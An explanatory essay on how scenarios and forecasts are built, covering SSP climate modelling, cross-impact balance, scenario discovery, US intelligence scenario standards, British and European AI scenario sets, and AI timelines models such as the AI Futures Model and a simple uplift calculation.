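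The remaining runs show how much the results depend on the modeller. Two teams with the same storyline, population and GDP must still decide what "high" energy intensity means. If one team assumes that energy use per dollar falls by 0.5% a year from 2010 to 2100, and the other assumes 1% a year, the first team's world will use about 57% more energy in 2100 (0.995⁹⁰ ÷ 0.99⁹⁰ = 1.57), although both have followed the instructions.

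The models also differ in structure. AIM/CGE works forward one period at a time, so its simulated decisions ignore later periods. REMIND-MAgPIE calculates the best path for the whole century at once, as if decision makers could foresee it. Such differences can determine whether a goal looks possible. Many models could not limit the greenhouse effect to the level consistent with 2°C of warming when they started from a pathway with high challenges to mitigation.

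The spread between models is incomplete because not every team ran every pathway. Teams ran SSP1 and SSP2 on all six models, SSP3 on five, SSP5 on four and SSP4 on three. A narrow range for SSP4 could therefore mean that the story leaves little room for interpretation, or only that fewer teams interpreted it.

Each marker comes from a different model, so the gap between the SSP3 and SSP5 markers mixes the effect of the story with the effect of the model. Riahi and colleagues report that the carbon price needed for the 2°C target differs by a factor of about three across the markers, and some of that difference may come from the models. To isolate the effect of the story, a researcher has to compare runs from one model, and only three models (AIM/CGE, GCAM and WITCH-GLOBIOM) covered all five pathways.

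### Can a reader follow the steps, and do the parts fit?

Critics have two standing complaints about scenarios made this way. Kosow (2015) states both precisely in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*.

Traceability means that a reader can follow how the makers reached their result. Kosow asks whether a reader can find out which developments the makers considered, how they thought those developments affect one another, how they built each scenario, and why they chose this set of scenarios. Alcamo had already admitted that storylines are hard to trace because their writers leave assumptions and mental models unstated. Kosow adds that models are no clearer to most outsiders. Even publicly available models can contain hundreds of assumptions that their builders never wrote down.

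The SSPs meet this standard in places. KC and Lutz publish their low, medium and high settings, and give the detailed assumptions behind them in a separate book. The numbers are harder to trace where each modelling team turns a phrase about energy or land into its own inputs. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues found the same weak point in all the energy studies they examined, where researchers simply asked experts or stakeholders for plausible numbers or looked for them in the literature. They accept that practice but want researchers, at a minimum, to disclose it and publish the numbers.

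Consistency means that the parts do not contradict each other. It can fail within a single story, between the scenarios in a set, between a story and its numbers, or between the writers' and the modellers' ideas of how the world works. A model can reveal contradictions only in the things it represents, though advocates of story-and-simulation often say that it will reveal them without mentioning this limit. For example, AIM/CGE can show whether energy supply matches demand in SSP3, but a model that does not represent governments cannot test whether trade barriers would make them more authoritarian.

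Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler later tested the IPCC's 2000 storylines. According to Kosow, they found that the storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the experienced team behind them had left out several fully consistent futures.

Some apparent inconsistencies are deliberate. The SSP baselines leave out the effects of warming on the economy, so SSP5 reaches an income of almost $140,000 per person despite its own emissions. This is odd as a description of a whole future, but it lets researchers calculate the damage separately without counting it twice.

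### Cross-impact balance

Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, is the main attempt to answer both complaints. Experts list the important factors, give each a few possible states, and score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). A computer then searches all the combinations and keeps the internally consistent ones.

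This invented example has three factors and is small enough to work by hand. Each factor has two states: international cooperation is strong or weak, income growth is fast or slow, and energy is low-carbon or coal-heavy. Each row below shows how one state pushes the other two factors. To keep the table short, the opposite state gets the same score with the opposite sign, so a push of +2 towards fast growth is also −2 for slow growth.

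| If this is the case | Push towards strong cooperation | Push towards fast growth | Push towards low-carbon energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cooperation | – | +2 | +2 |
| Weak cooperation | – | −2 | −2 |
| Fast growth | +2 | – | −1 |
| Slow growth | −2 | – | 0 |
| Low-carbon energy | +1 | 0 | – |
| Coal-heavy energy | −1 | +1 | – |

To test a combination, the analyst adds up the pushes on each factor from the states of the other two. A positive total favours the state named at the top of the column, and a negative total favours its opposite. The combination passes if no factor would score higher in another state.

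Weak cooperation, slow growth and coal-heavy energy are a rough sketch of SSP3. The total for cooperation is −2 − 1 = −3, which favours weak cooperation. For growth it is −2 + 1 = −1, which favours slow growth, and for energy it is −2 + 0 = −2, which favours coal. All three results match the combination, so it passes.

The combination of strong cooperation, fast growth and coal, which resembles SSP5, fails. Cooperation scores 2 − 1 = +1 and growth scores 2 + 1 = +3, so both stay as they are, but energy scores 2 − 1 = +1, which favours low-carbon supply over coal. Only two of the eight possible combinations pass: the sketch of SSP3 and one that resembles SSP1, with strong cooperation, fast growth and low-carbon energy.

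This result depends on the experts' scores, so it does not prove SSP5 impossible. If the experts decided that fast growth pushes harder towards coal and changed that score from −1 to −2, the total for energy would be 0 whenever cooperation is strong and growth is fast. Neither energy state would then beat the other, and the sketches of SSP1 and SSP5 would both pass. With a score of −3, SSP5 would pass and SSP1 would fail. The example also treats cooperation as a single factor, while O'Neill and colleagues make cooperation in SSP5 effective for development but weaker for the environment. A table with two kinds of cooperation could represent that. Scoring lets a critic point to one score and dispute it, which is much harder to do with a paragraph of prose.

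A cross-impact balance analysis typically has 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each. Fifteen factors with three states make more than 14 million combinations, too many for any workshop to discuss. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues list seven strengths and seven weaknesses that researchers have reported. The review's lead author invented the method, so the weaknesses may be more informative than the strengths. Scoring takes so much time that experts have to leave out secondary factors. Scores for pairs of factors don't work well when a third factor changes the relationship. The experts' worldviews shape the scores, and the arithmetic can make those views look more objective than they are. Modellers must also invent the many inputs that no storyline mentions.

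Kosow tested the method in two projects that combined it with computer models, and interviewed 32 people. One project was on Germany in 2030 and the other on Lima's water supply in 2040. In both, participants and outsiders could easily see which developments the makers had assumed. But outsiders had trouble seeing how the makers thought those developments influenced one another, because the written storylines hid that part of the table. In Lima, the group dropped the method's result for one of its four scenarios to keep members' support.

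### Running the model first and choosing the stories afterwards

Cross-impact balance can yield far more storylines than anyone would write. One German energy study in Weimer-Jehle and colleagues' sample used 1,725 for statistical analysis and only four in detail. With that many, researchers can do the calculations first and choose the stories afterwards. The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios for Britain partly followed this order. The researchers began with several numerical descriptions of energy demand at the end of the transition, then worked out the model inputs for each and the kind of society that could reach it.

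Rozenberg, Guivarch, Lempert and Hallegatte (2014), in *Building SSPs for climate policy analysis*, proposed building the SSPs backwards. They listed factors that might make mitigation or adaptation harder, ran an energy and economy model with many combinations of them, and placed every run on the two axes that O'Neill and colleagues used. They then used statistical software to identify the factors that the runs in each corner had in common. The most important were modest energy use, equality, and how quickly poor countries catch up with rich ones. They had difficulty finding anything that distinguished the runs in the middle, which suggests that SSP2 is a label for whatever is not extreme rather than a story with causes of its own.

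Their method is a form of scenario discovery, which Bryant and Lempert (2010) set out in *Thinking inside the box*. An analyst runs a model many times with different inputs, marks the runs that produce an outcome of interest, such as a policy costing too much, and searches for a simple rule about the inputs that identifies those runs. The search starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one input's range, so that the marked runs make up a growing share of those left. The remaining "box" of input ranges becomes the scenario, and the analyst writes its story last.

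Analysts judge a box by its coverage, which is the share of all marked runs that fall inside it, and its density, which is the share of runs inside it that are marked. In the data-centre example from the opening section, the marked runs are the 27% that broke the grid ceiling. The box "b is above 0.10", meaning fast growth after 2030, contains 31% of all runs and has a coverage of about 83% and a density of about 73%. An equally large box based on growth before 2030, "a is above 0.145", has a coverage of only about 52% and a density of about 45%. The storyline worth writing is therefore about a boom that continues into the 2030s, because growth after 2030 matters more to whether the ceiling is broken than growth before it.

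The analyst does not have to guess which factors matter most, and a reader can check the choice by repeating the search. But Rozenberg and colleagues still had to draw up their list of factors before running anything, and the algorithm can only sort futures the model can produce.

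## How do intelligence agencies and governments build and label alternative futures?

Intelligence analysts and civil servants build their long-range scenarios mainly from expert discussion, because nobody can reliably model a coup or a trade war with equations. Labels matter because readers also receive forecasts, sometimes from the same office, and can easily confuse them with scenarios.

### How the National Intelligence Council built Global Trends 2040

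The National Intelligence Council analyses long-range questions for the US intelligence agencies. From 1997 it published a *Global Trends* report every four years, early in each presidential term, to help the administration plan its national security strategy. The Council's Strategic Futures Group wrote the seventh edition, which appeared in March 2021 and looked ahead to 2040.

The group began with four "structural forces" (population, environment, economics and technology) because it could project these "with a reasonable degree of confidence". In the National Intelligence Council's scheme, these forces set the bounds of the future world. The group then considered how societies, states and the international system might respond, which is harder to foresee because it depends on human choices. Finally, it identified the main uncertainties, which were how severe global problems become, how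 states and other actors deal with one another, and what governments prioritize.

Combining these gave five scenarios, which the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* names as follows:

- **Renaissance of Democracies:** the United States and its allies lead a revival of open societies.
- **A World Adrift:** international rules weaken, and China gains ground without dominating.
- **Competitive Coexistence:** the United States and China trade heavily while competing for leadership.
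- **Separate Silos:** globalisation breaks down and countries retreat into self-sufficient blocs.
- **Tragedy and Mobilization:** environmental disasters cause a food crisis, which leads to radical reform.

The group consulted academics, foresight specialists, African civil society organisations and high school students in Washington. It also reviewed earlier editions. Some had described a possible pandemic, but after COVID-19 the National Intelligence Council admitted it had lacked a full picture of how disruptive one could be.

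### Directive 203 and its probability words

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015) sets the standards for written analysis in US intelligence agencies. Congress had called for such standards in 2004, after intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons. Four of the directive's requirements affect how analysts label the future.

Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is, what access a source had and whether someone might be trying to deceive them.

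They must also separate information from assumptions and judgements. If satellite images show tanker trucks at a missile site, the presence of the trucks is information, the belief that they carry fuel is an assumption, and the conclusion that a launch is likely within a week is a judgement. An analyst whose argument depends on the fuel assumption must state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

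When analysts express likelihood in words, the directive fixes what the words mean:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

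Analysts must distinguish likelihood from confidence, which describes how well supported a judgement is. Anyone can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. An analyst with one old source may think a launch is likely but have low confidence in that judgement. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could take "high confidence" to mean "high probability".

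These words suit single events better than stories. If a storyline has five steps, each "likely" once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a 5% (0.55⁵) to 33% (0.8⁵) chance of happening, which makes it "very unlikely" or "unlikely".

### Which rules apply to scenarios

The Council kept some of these rules for its scenarios and set others aside:

| Rule | Estimates | Global Trends 2040 scenarios |
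|---|---|---|
| Explain the evidence and its gaps | Required | Kept |
| Separate assumptions from judgements | Required | Kept as a principle, but a storyline runs assumed events and their consequences together |
| Consider alternatives | Required | The five scenarios are the alternatives |
| State the likelihood of major judgements | Required | Set aside: the scenarios "are not intended to be predictions" |
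| State confidence in the basis for a judgement | Required | Given in general terms for the structural forces only |
| Avoid advocating policy | Required | Kept |

Directive 203 calls for analysts to imagine possible futures as part of considering alternatives. It lists likelihood among the things they may address, so presenting five unranked futures does not clearly violate it. The National Intelligence Council also warned readers that the report was more speculative than most intelligence assessments. The report gave the Council's own perspective, whereas a National Intelligence Estimate is a formal judgement that the agencies coordinate.

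The 2021 edition was the last one before the government closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote it. On 20 August 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) announced that it would shrink by over 40%. In a fact sheet, ODNI accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda and said that the director, Tulsi Gabbard, had her team review a draft of the 2025 edition, which they found to "violate professional analytic tradecraft standards". Gabbard made a similar accusation in a letter to staff, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025).

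Former officials gave The New York Times another explanation for the elimination of the Global Trends report, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They said the report's treatment of climate change got in the way of the administration's support for fossil fuels.

ODNI did not say which standards the draft broke. It complained that the draft's agenda ran counter to the president's national security priorities, but that is not a fault under Directive 203, which tells analysts to stay independent of political considerations. Arguing for a policy would be a fault, and only the draft itself could show whether it did. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) deals mainly with the next year, so it does not replace a report that looked 20 years ahead.

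### Do structured techniques improve judgement?

Intelligence agencies also train analysts in structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to expose an analyst's reasoning and reduce bias. One is building alternative futures. Another is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst lists rival explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the one with the least evidence against it.

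Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) found in a RAND study, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, that the agencies had taught these techniques for years without measuring whether they worked. In the study's small pilot, intelligence publications that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than those that did not. This supports the use of scenarios, which are meant to broaden that range. But the pilot did not measure accuracy, and analysts may choose the techniques for questions that already have many possible outcomes.

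Experiments on ACH have had poor results. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a task for which the researchers knew the correct probabilities. Analysts trained in ACH skipped some of its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, was mixed, and ACH may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

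*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts newly trained in ACH with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. For example, if an analyst gives three rival explanations 60%, 40% and 30%, which total 130%, the adjustment takes 10 points off each so that they total 100%.

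*Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that a technique designed to cure overconfidence can push analysts into underconfidence, and that splitting a problem into many small judgements may add random error. The second point applies to any scenario method that builds a future from a grid of separate scores. The ACH experiments provide little evidence about scenarios, because the analysts were choosing between explanations with a known answer. A set of scenarios has no such answer, so researchers would have to test whether its users noticed more or planned better.

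### Britain's first AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) began as preparation for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The Office, which advises ministers on science, consulted more than 70 experts and published the scenarios in April 2025.

Its staff and experts first listed 27 things they were unsure about and grouped them into five critical uncertainties. They then gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030:

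- **Capability:** gradual improvement, or early forms of general AI that set their own goals.
- **Ownership, access and constraints:** control by a few large companies, or many small developers and open models.
- **Safety:** safeguards that keep pace with AI, or safeguards that lag behind it.
- **Level and distribution of use:** AI in many daily activities, or in few.
- **Geopolitical context:** more international cooperation, or less.

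Five uncertainties with two outcomes each make 32 combinations. The Office called this an unrealistic simplification but needed it to keep the number manageable.

The team then compared every pair of outcomes and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent. For example, deciding that highly capable AI could not coexist with low use would have removed 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways.

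Thirteen combinations passed the consistency test, and the experts voted to choose the five most diverse and interesting. The other eight were not written up, so a future's absence from the set does not mean that the experts thought it impossible.

In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, developers release powerful open models that cause accidents and invite misuse. In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, technology firms control capable but narrow systems that displace workers. In *AI "Wild West"*, there are many moderately capable systems and malicious use is widespread. In *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge*, one system may have become too general for anyone to test fully. In *AI Disappoints*, progress is slower than investors had hoped.

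The Office calls a scenario "plausible" if the experts generally felt it could happen. It left new action by the British government out of the scenarios so that officials could add their own policies and see what changed. Since most of the experts thought that avoiding the risks would take government action, the Office included no largely favourable future. Members of the public who discussed the scenarios put safety above capability and found risks easier to imagine than benefits, but the scenarios they were shown had been chosen to be difficult.

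### The 2026 update

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updated the set on 15 June 2026, with help from the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Office made job losses a separate uncertainty, so that a scenario could have widespread use of AI without widespread unemployment. It also replaced the two-ended choices with scores from 1 to 5. These are the scores in the scenario narratives:

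| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. The Office wrote Augmented Growth as a new scenario to balance opportunities against risks. In it, people stay involved in most work and the economy booms.

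The scores are relative to what the Office thinks possible by 2030, so a 1 in this set means something different from a 1 in the earlier set. In 2023 the low end of the capability scale was AI that answers requests under human supervision, and by 2026 it was AI that automates many digital tasks. The scores are also less precise than they seem, since Slow Burn scores 3 for access in its narrative but 2 in the Office's comparison with the earlier set.

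Six uncertainties with five possible scores each allow 15,625 combinations (5⁶), and the five chosen scenarios leave large gaps. The only scenario with very high capability also has the worst security and the least cooperation, so a reader cannot tell which dangers come from capability and which come from the race between countries. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The Office acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would be used more, and that law, culture or limited access could prevent this.

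The Office again left out British government action, but the Augmented Growth scenario implies some. It depends on safety standards shared among allies, including the Five Eyes countries, one of which is Britain. Because the scenario assumes Britain has already helped negotiate these standards, an official cannot easily use it to test whether Britain should take part in the negotiations.

Two scenarios show how much a story's outcome can depend on an economic assumption within it. In both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, only half of the workers displaced by AI find new jobs. In Transformation Economy, falling wages cut consumer spending and profits flow abroad, which cancels almost all the growth that AI should bring. In Take-Off, unemployment is even higher, yet the economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom because the rich spend more and companies invest heavily. Either mechanism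 is plausible, and which one dominates depends on how much the rich spend and where profits go. A model could examine both factors. The Office says further modelling on productivity and growth is under way.

Measurements play a smaller part. The Office cites METR, a research organisation that tracks how long the software tasks that AI can complete about half the time would take a person. This length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months, though elsewhere the Office gives a doubling time of about seven months. A month of work is about 167 hours, or nearly four doublings from 12 hours, so AI would reach it in early 2027 at the faster rate and in mid-2028 at the slower one. Yet in the two scenarios that the Office describes as a continuation of current trends, AI does tasks of "a month or longer" only in 2029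 or 2030. The Office warns that METR's figures come from structured work that is easy to check, and says that it did not simply extrapolate them. It may have allowed for messier kinds of work, but it does not say by how much.

The Office put estimates of likelihood outside the scope of the project, but still made some judgements of likelihood. One of its key findings is that the market for the most advanced AI is "expected" to stay highly concentrated towards 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at that level, so the finding implies that this scenario is less likely than the others. The Office asks readers not to treat the findings as predictions, though the word "expected" implies a prediction.

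Users also add their own likelihoods. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That choice made sense for planning, but it dropped both futures in which progress slows. The department then tested the remaining three in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others.

### The Centre for Future Generations

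The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar method and published more of its working. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, present five scenarios dated 10 July 2025. Each has two endings:

| Scenario | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter | Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | The agent economy | Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia | Unstable pause |
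| Arms race | Hot war | Multipolar world |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution | Loss of control |

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine that were important to decisions and as independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definition, such as whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers. Staff eliminated those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty outside experts, none from AI companies, then commented on drafts.

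The Centre published four of the exclusions with its reasons. One rules out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI can automate AI research, because governments would otherwise have too little to gain from one. Another removes futures in which powerful open models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The Centre left these out because misuse matters more to policymakers, although it does not consider them unlikely. A reader who judged the danger of open models by counting the scenarios would therefore overestimate it.

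Publishing the rules also exposes mistakes. The Centre's shorthand for the rule on open models describes the opposite case, in which safeguards fail. Even if staff applied all four exclusions strictly, 210 combinations would remain. Narrowing these to ten relied mostly on judgement rather than logic, as the narrowing in Britain relied mostly on the expert vote.

Each story in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* opens with a list of baseline assumptions. Plateau assumes that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, AI agents struggle with long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly, and investors lose interest. Readers can drop a scenario when events contradict its assumptions, and they can also check whether the story is consistent with them. In Plateau's "Decentralised mayhem" ending, one company's huge training run produces an agent that works reliably for long periods,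 which contradicts the first two assumptions. Britain's Office gives a table of economic assumptions for its scenarios, but describes the causes of faster or slower AI progress only in the narratives.

The Centre's scenarios include government action, which the British team left out. One of the Centre's nine questions is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, sign a binding AI safety agreement. This makes the scenarios useful to a reader who wants to know what such a treaty might lead to, but less useful for testing a new policy, because the governments in them have already responded.

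The Centre for Future Generations derived its numbers from the stories. The computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and growth slows faster in Plateau. The Centre also estimated scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning research on which a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. For the end of 2025 it gave Take-off 1.21, which was also the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus, and its other fast scenarios similar scores. The Centre decided against assigning likelihoods, but anyone who trusted the Metaculus forecasters would have taken the fast scenarios for the central ones, at least at the start.

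The British and European sets are similar, and both include a slowdown and a runaway acceleration. This similarity is weak evidence that these are the right futures to consider, because the projects shared advisers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs contributed to both. The Centre also consulted members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, and used that group's projections of computing power as an upper limit for its own.

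## How does a model produce a forecast of AI?

A forecasting model calculates how capable AI will be, whereas the British and European teams chose this for each of their futures. The model uses the same Monte Carlo procedure as the data-centre example, but its equations link quantities such as computing power and the number of researchers. Each run continues until AI reaches a chosen milestone, and the dates at which the runs reach it form a distribution.

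### A small model, step by step

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), written by Thomas Kwa, has only eight parameters. It follows four quantities:

- C, the computing power, or compute, available to AI developers
- L, the amount of human research labour
- S, software efficiency, which rises as better algorithms get more out of the same compute
- f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do

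Kwa set the paths of C and L in advance. The other two come from equations:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × ln(C × S / E)))

In the equation for S, people work only on tasks that AI cannot do, so dividing L by 1 − f gives the labour on each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ set how much adding labour and compute helps, and β sets how much harder each further improvement is to find.

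Suppose α is 0.2, ζ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, all within Kwa's ranges. At the start of the simulation, labour doubles each year, compute grows 2.6-fold and software improves 5-fold. After a year, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 1.15 (2^0.2) and the extra compute by 1.95 (2.6^0.7), while the greater difficulty of further improvement divides it by 2.24 (5^0.5). These effects almost exactly cancel, so software keeps improving 5-fold a year. If AI's share of the tasks also rises from 50% to 75%, people have half as many tasks left, and labour per task doubles again. The growth rate then rises by 15%, and software improves about 6.4-fold a year. Better software raises AI's share further, but this feedback loop is fairly weak here because research depends more on compute than on labour.

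In the equation for f, the product C × S is effective compute. E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly that share rises as effective compute grows. Going from 50% to 99% takes a 99^(1/v)-fold increase in effective compute. If 1/v is 3, that is about 970,000-fold, which takes 5.4 years at the starting pace of 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, which gives 2.7 to 7.5 years by the same calculation.

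The full simulation lets the pace change and draws every parameter from a triangular distribution, whose probability rises linearly to a peak and then falls linearly. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. Changing v or β moves that date the most.

### What the random draws add

Kwa calls the parameter ranges "basically educated guesses". A Monte Carlo simulation turns such guesses into a probability, but the probability is no more reliable than the guesses. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate whether software progress would speed up once AI does all AI research. Progress accelerates if r, the return to software research, is above 1. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6 and use log-uniform distributions, in which equal percentage steps are equally likely. A log-uniform distribution over that range has a median of 1.2, the square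 root of 0.4 × 3.6, and 58% of its probability lies above 1. Davidson and Houlden report the same median and about a 60% chance of acceleration, so their results follow almost entirely from the two ends of the range. If the lower end were 0.2, the chance would be 44%.

Modellers must also decide whether to link the random draws of different parameters. If two parameters each have a 10% chance of a value that implies very fast progress, both will have such a value in 1% of runs if the draws are independent, and in 10% if they are fully linked. Kwa draws the parameters independently. The larger AI Futures Model links the parameters for progress in coding to those for progress in choosing experiments, so more of its runs have fast progress in both.

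According to METR, testing such a model on data from before 2026 is probably not feasible, because AI did little AI research before 2025. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its probabilities against. They want independent institutions to test the influential models, as happens in climate modelling and macroeconomics.

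### From Davidson's model to the AI Futures Model

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model is a precursor of these models. Davidson used Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, which are comparisons with the human brain, to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, and added the effect of AI on AI research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives equations for the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research, with reinvestment linking them. The model estimates when AI could do all cognitive work and how much earlier it could do 20% of it. Epoch AI put an interactive version online as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. With Davidson's original settings, the model put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and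 the same model with updated inputs gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner of the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025. Their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides future AI progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or progress slows.

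The same feedback loop runs through all three stages. More effective compute lets AI do more of the coding, so the company can set up experiments faster. Experiments also need compute, so faster coding helps less and less. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment. Successful experiments raise software efficiency, and therefore effective compute, but new ideas become harder to find.

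The loop speeds up if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of research, and slows down otherwise. With Lifland's median parameters in December, each doubling in the speed of AI research would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste were improving. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling was faster than the last, and in 17% it took 70% as long or less. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took 70% as long as the one before, the infinite series would take 20 months (6 ÷ 0.3), although real progress would reach physical limits first. A small change in this ratio can therefore turn a gradual slowdown into an explosion. The August 2026 revision made very fast takeoffs less likely by including the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software.

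### Three ways to fix the Automated Coder milestone

To forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute that milestone takes. Nobody can measure this in advance, so it is inferred from an observed trend. The model originally used the trend in time horizons, and two alternatives were added in August.

The first method extrapolates METR's measurements of task length, known as time horizons, to the horizon that the authors guess corresponds to an Automated Coder. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the median requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, measured at an 80% success rate. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to how impressive the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 was, so the new value came from an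 impression rather than a measurement.

The trend's shape matters more. A time horizon has to double ten times to grow from 2 hours to about a working year. If the first doubling takes four months, all ten take 40 months at a constant pace, 26 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 64 months if each takes 10% longer. AI Futures Project staff expect the doublings to get easier, because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. METR found that changing this assumption could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, so it left time horizons out of its own model.

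Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The AI Futures Project estimates the present uplift and how fast it is rising, and its model calculates when the AIs alone would be worth more than the engineers. The project gives this method the most weight, mainly because its forecasters find it easier to say how much uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder than how long a time horizon does. The main disadvantage is that uplift is hard to measure.

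The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index is now rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect growth to slow and use a median of 5- to 7-fold a year as the current rate. They guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it reaches the milestone. If that guess is ten times too high, the forecast date is about 14 to 17 months too late at those growth rates. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

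Each author assigns weights to the methods, and the model uses them to combine the resulting distributions. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is some evidence for that date, since a badly wrong guess in one method would probably have made it disagree with the others. But the methods use the same projections of compute and labour and the same feedback equations, and the same people chose the parameter values. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have leaned towards values that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of a simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters.

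### The uplift calculation

The simple uplift model has three parameters and needs no simulation. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part above 1 is AI's contribution. If U is the present uplift, U* the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone and d the doubling time, the wait is:

T = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Changing one value at a time gives these results, counted from the update of 16 August 2026:

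| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at milestone | Doublings needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 6.57 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 2.66 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The target matters least. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the forecast date by less than four months. The date depends mainly on the present uplift and its doubling time, and the evidence on both is poor.

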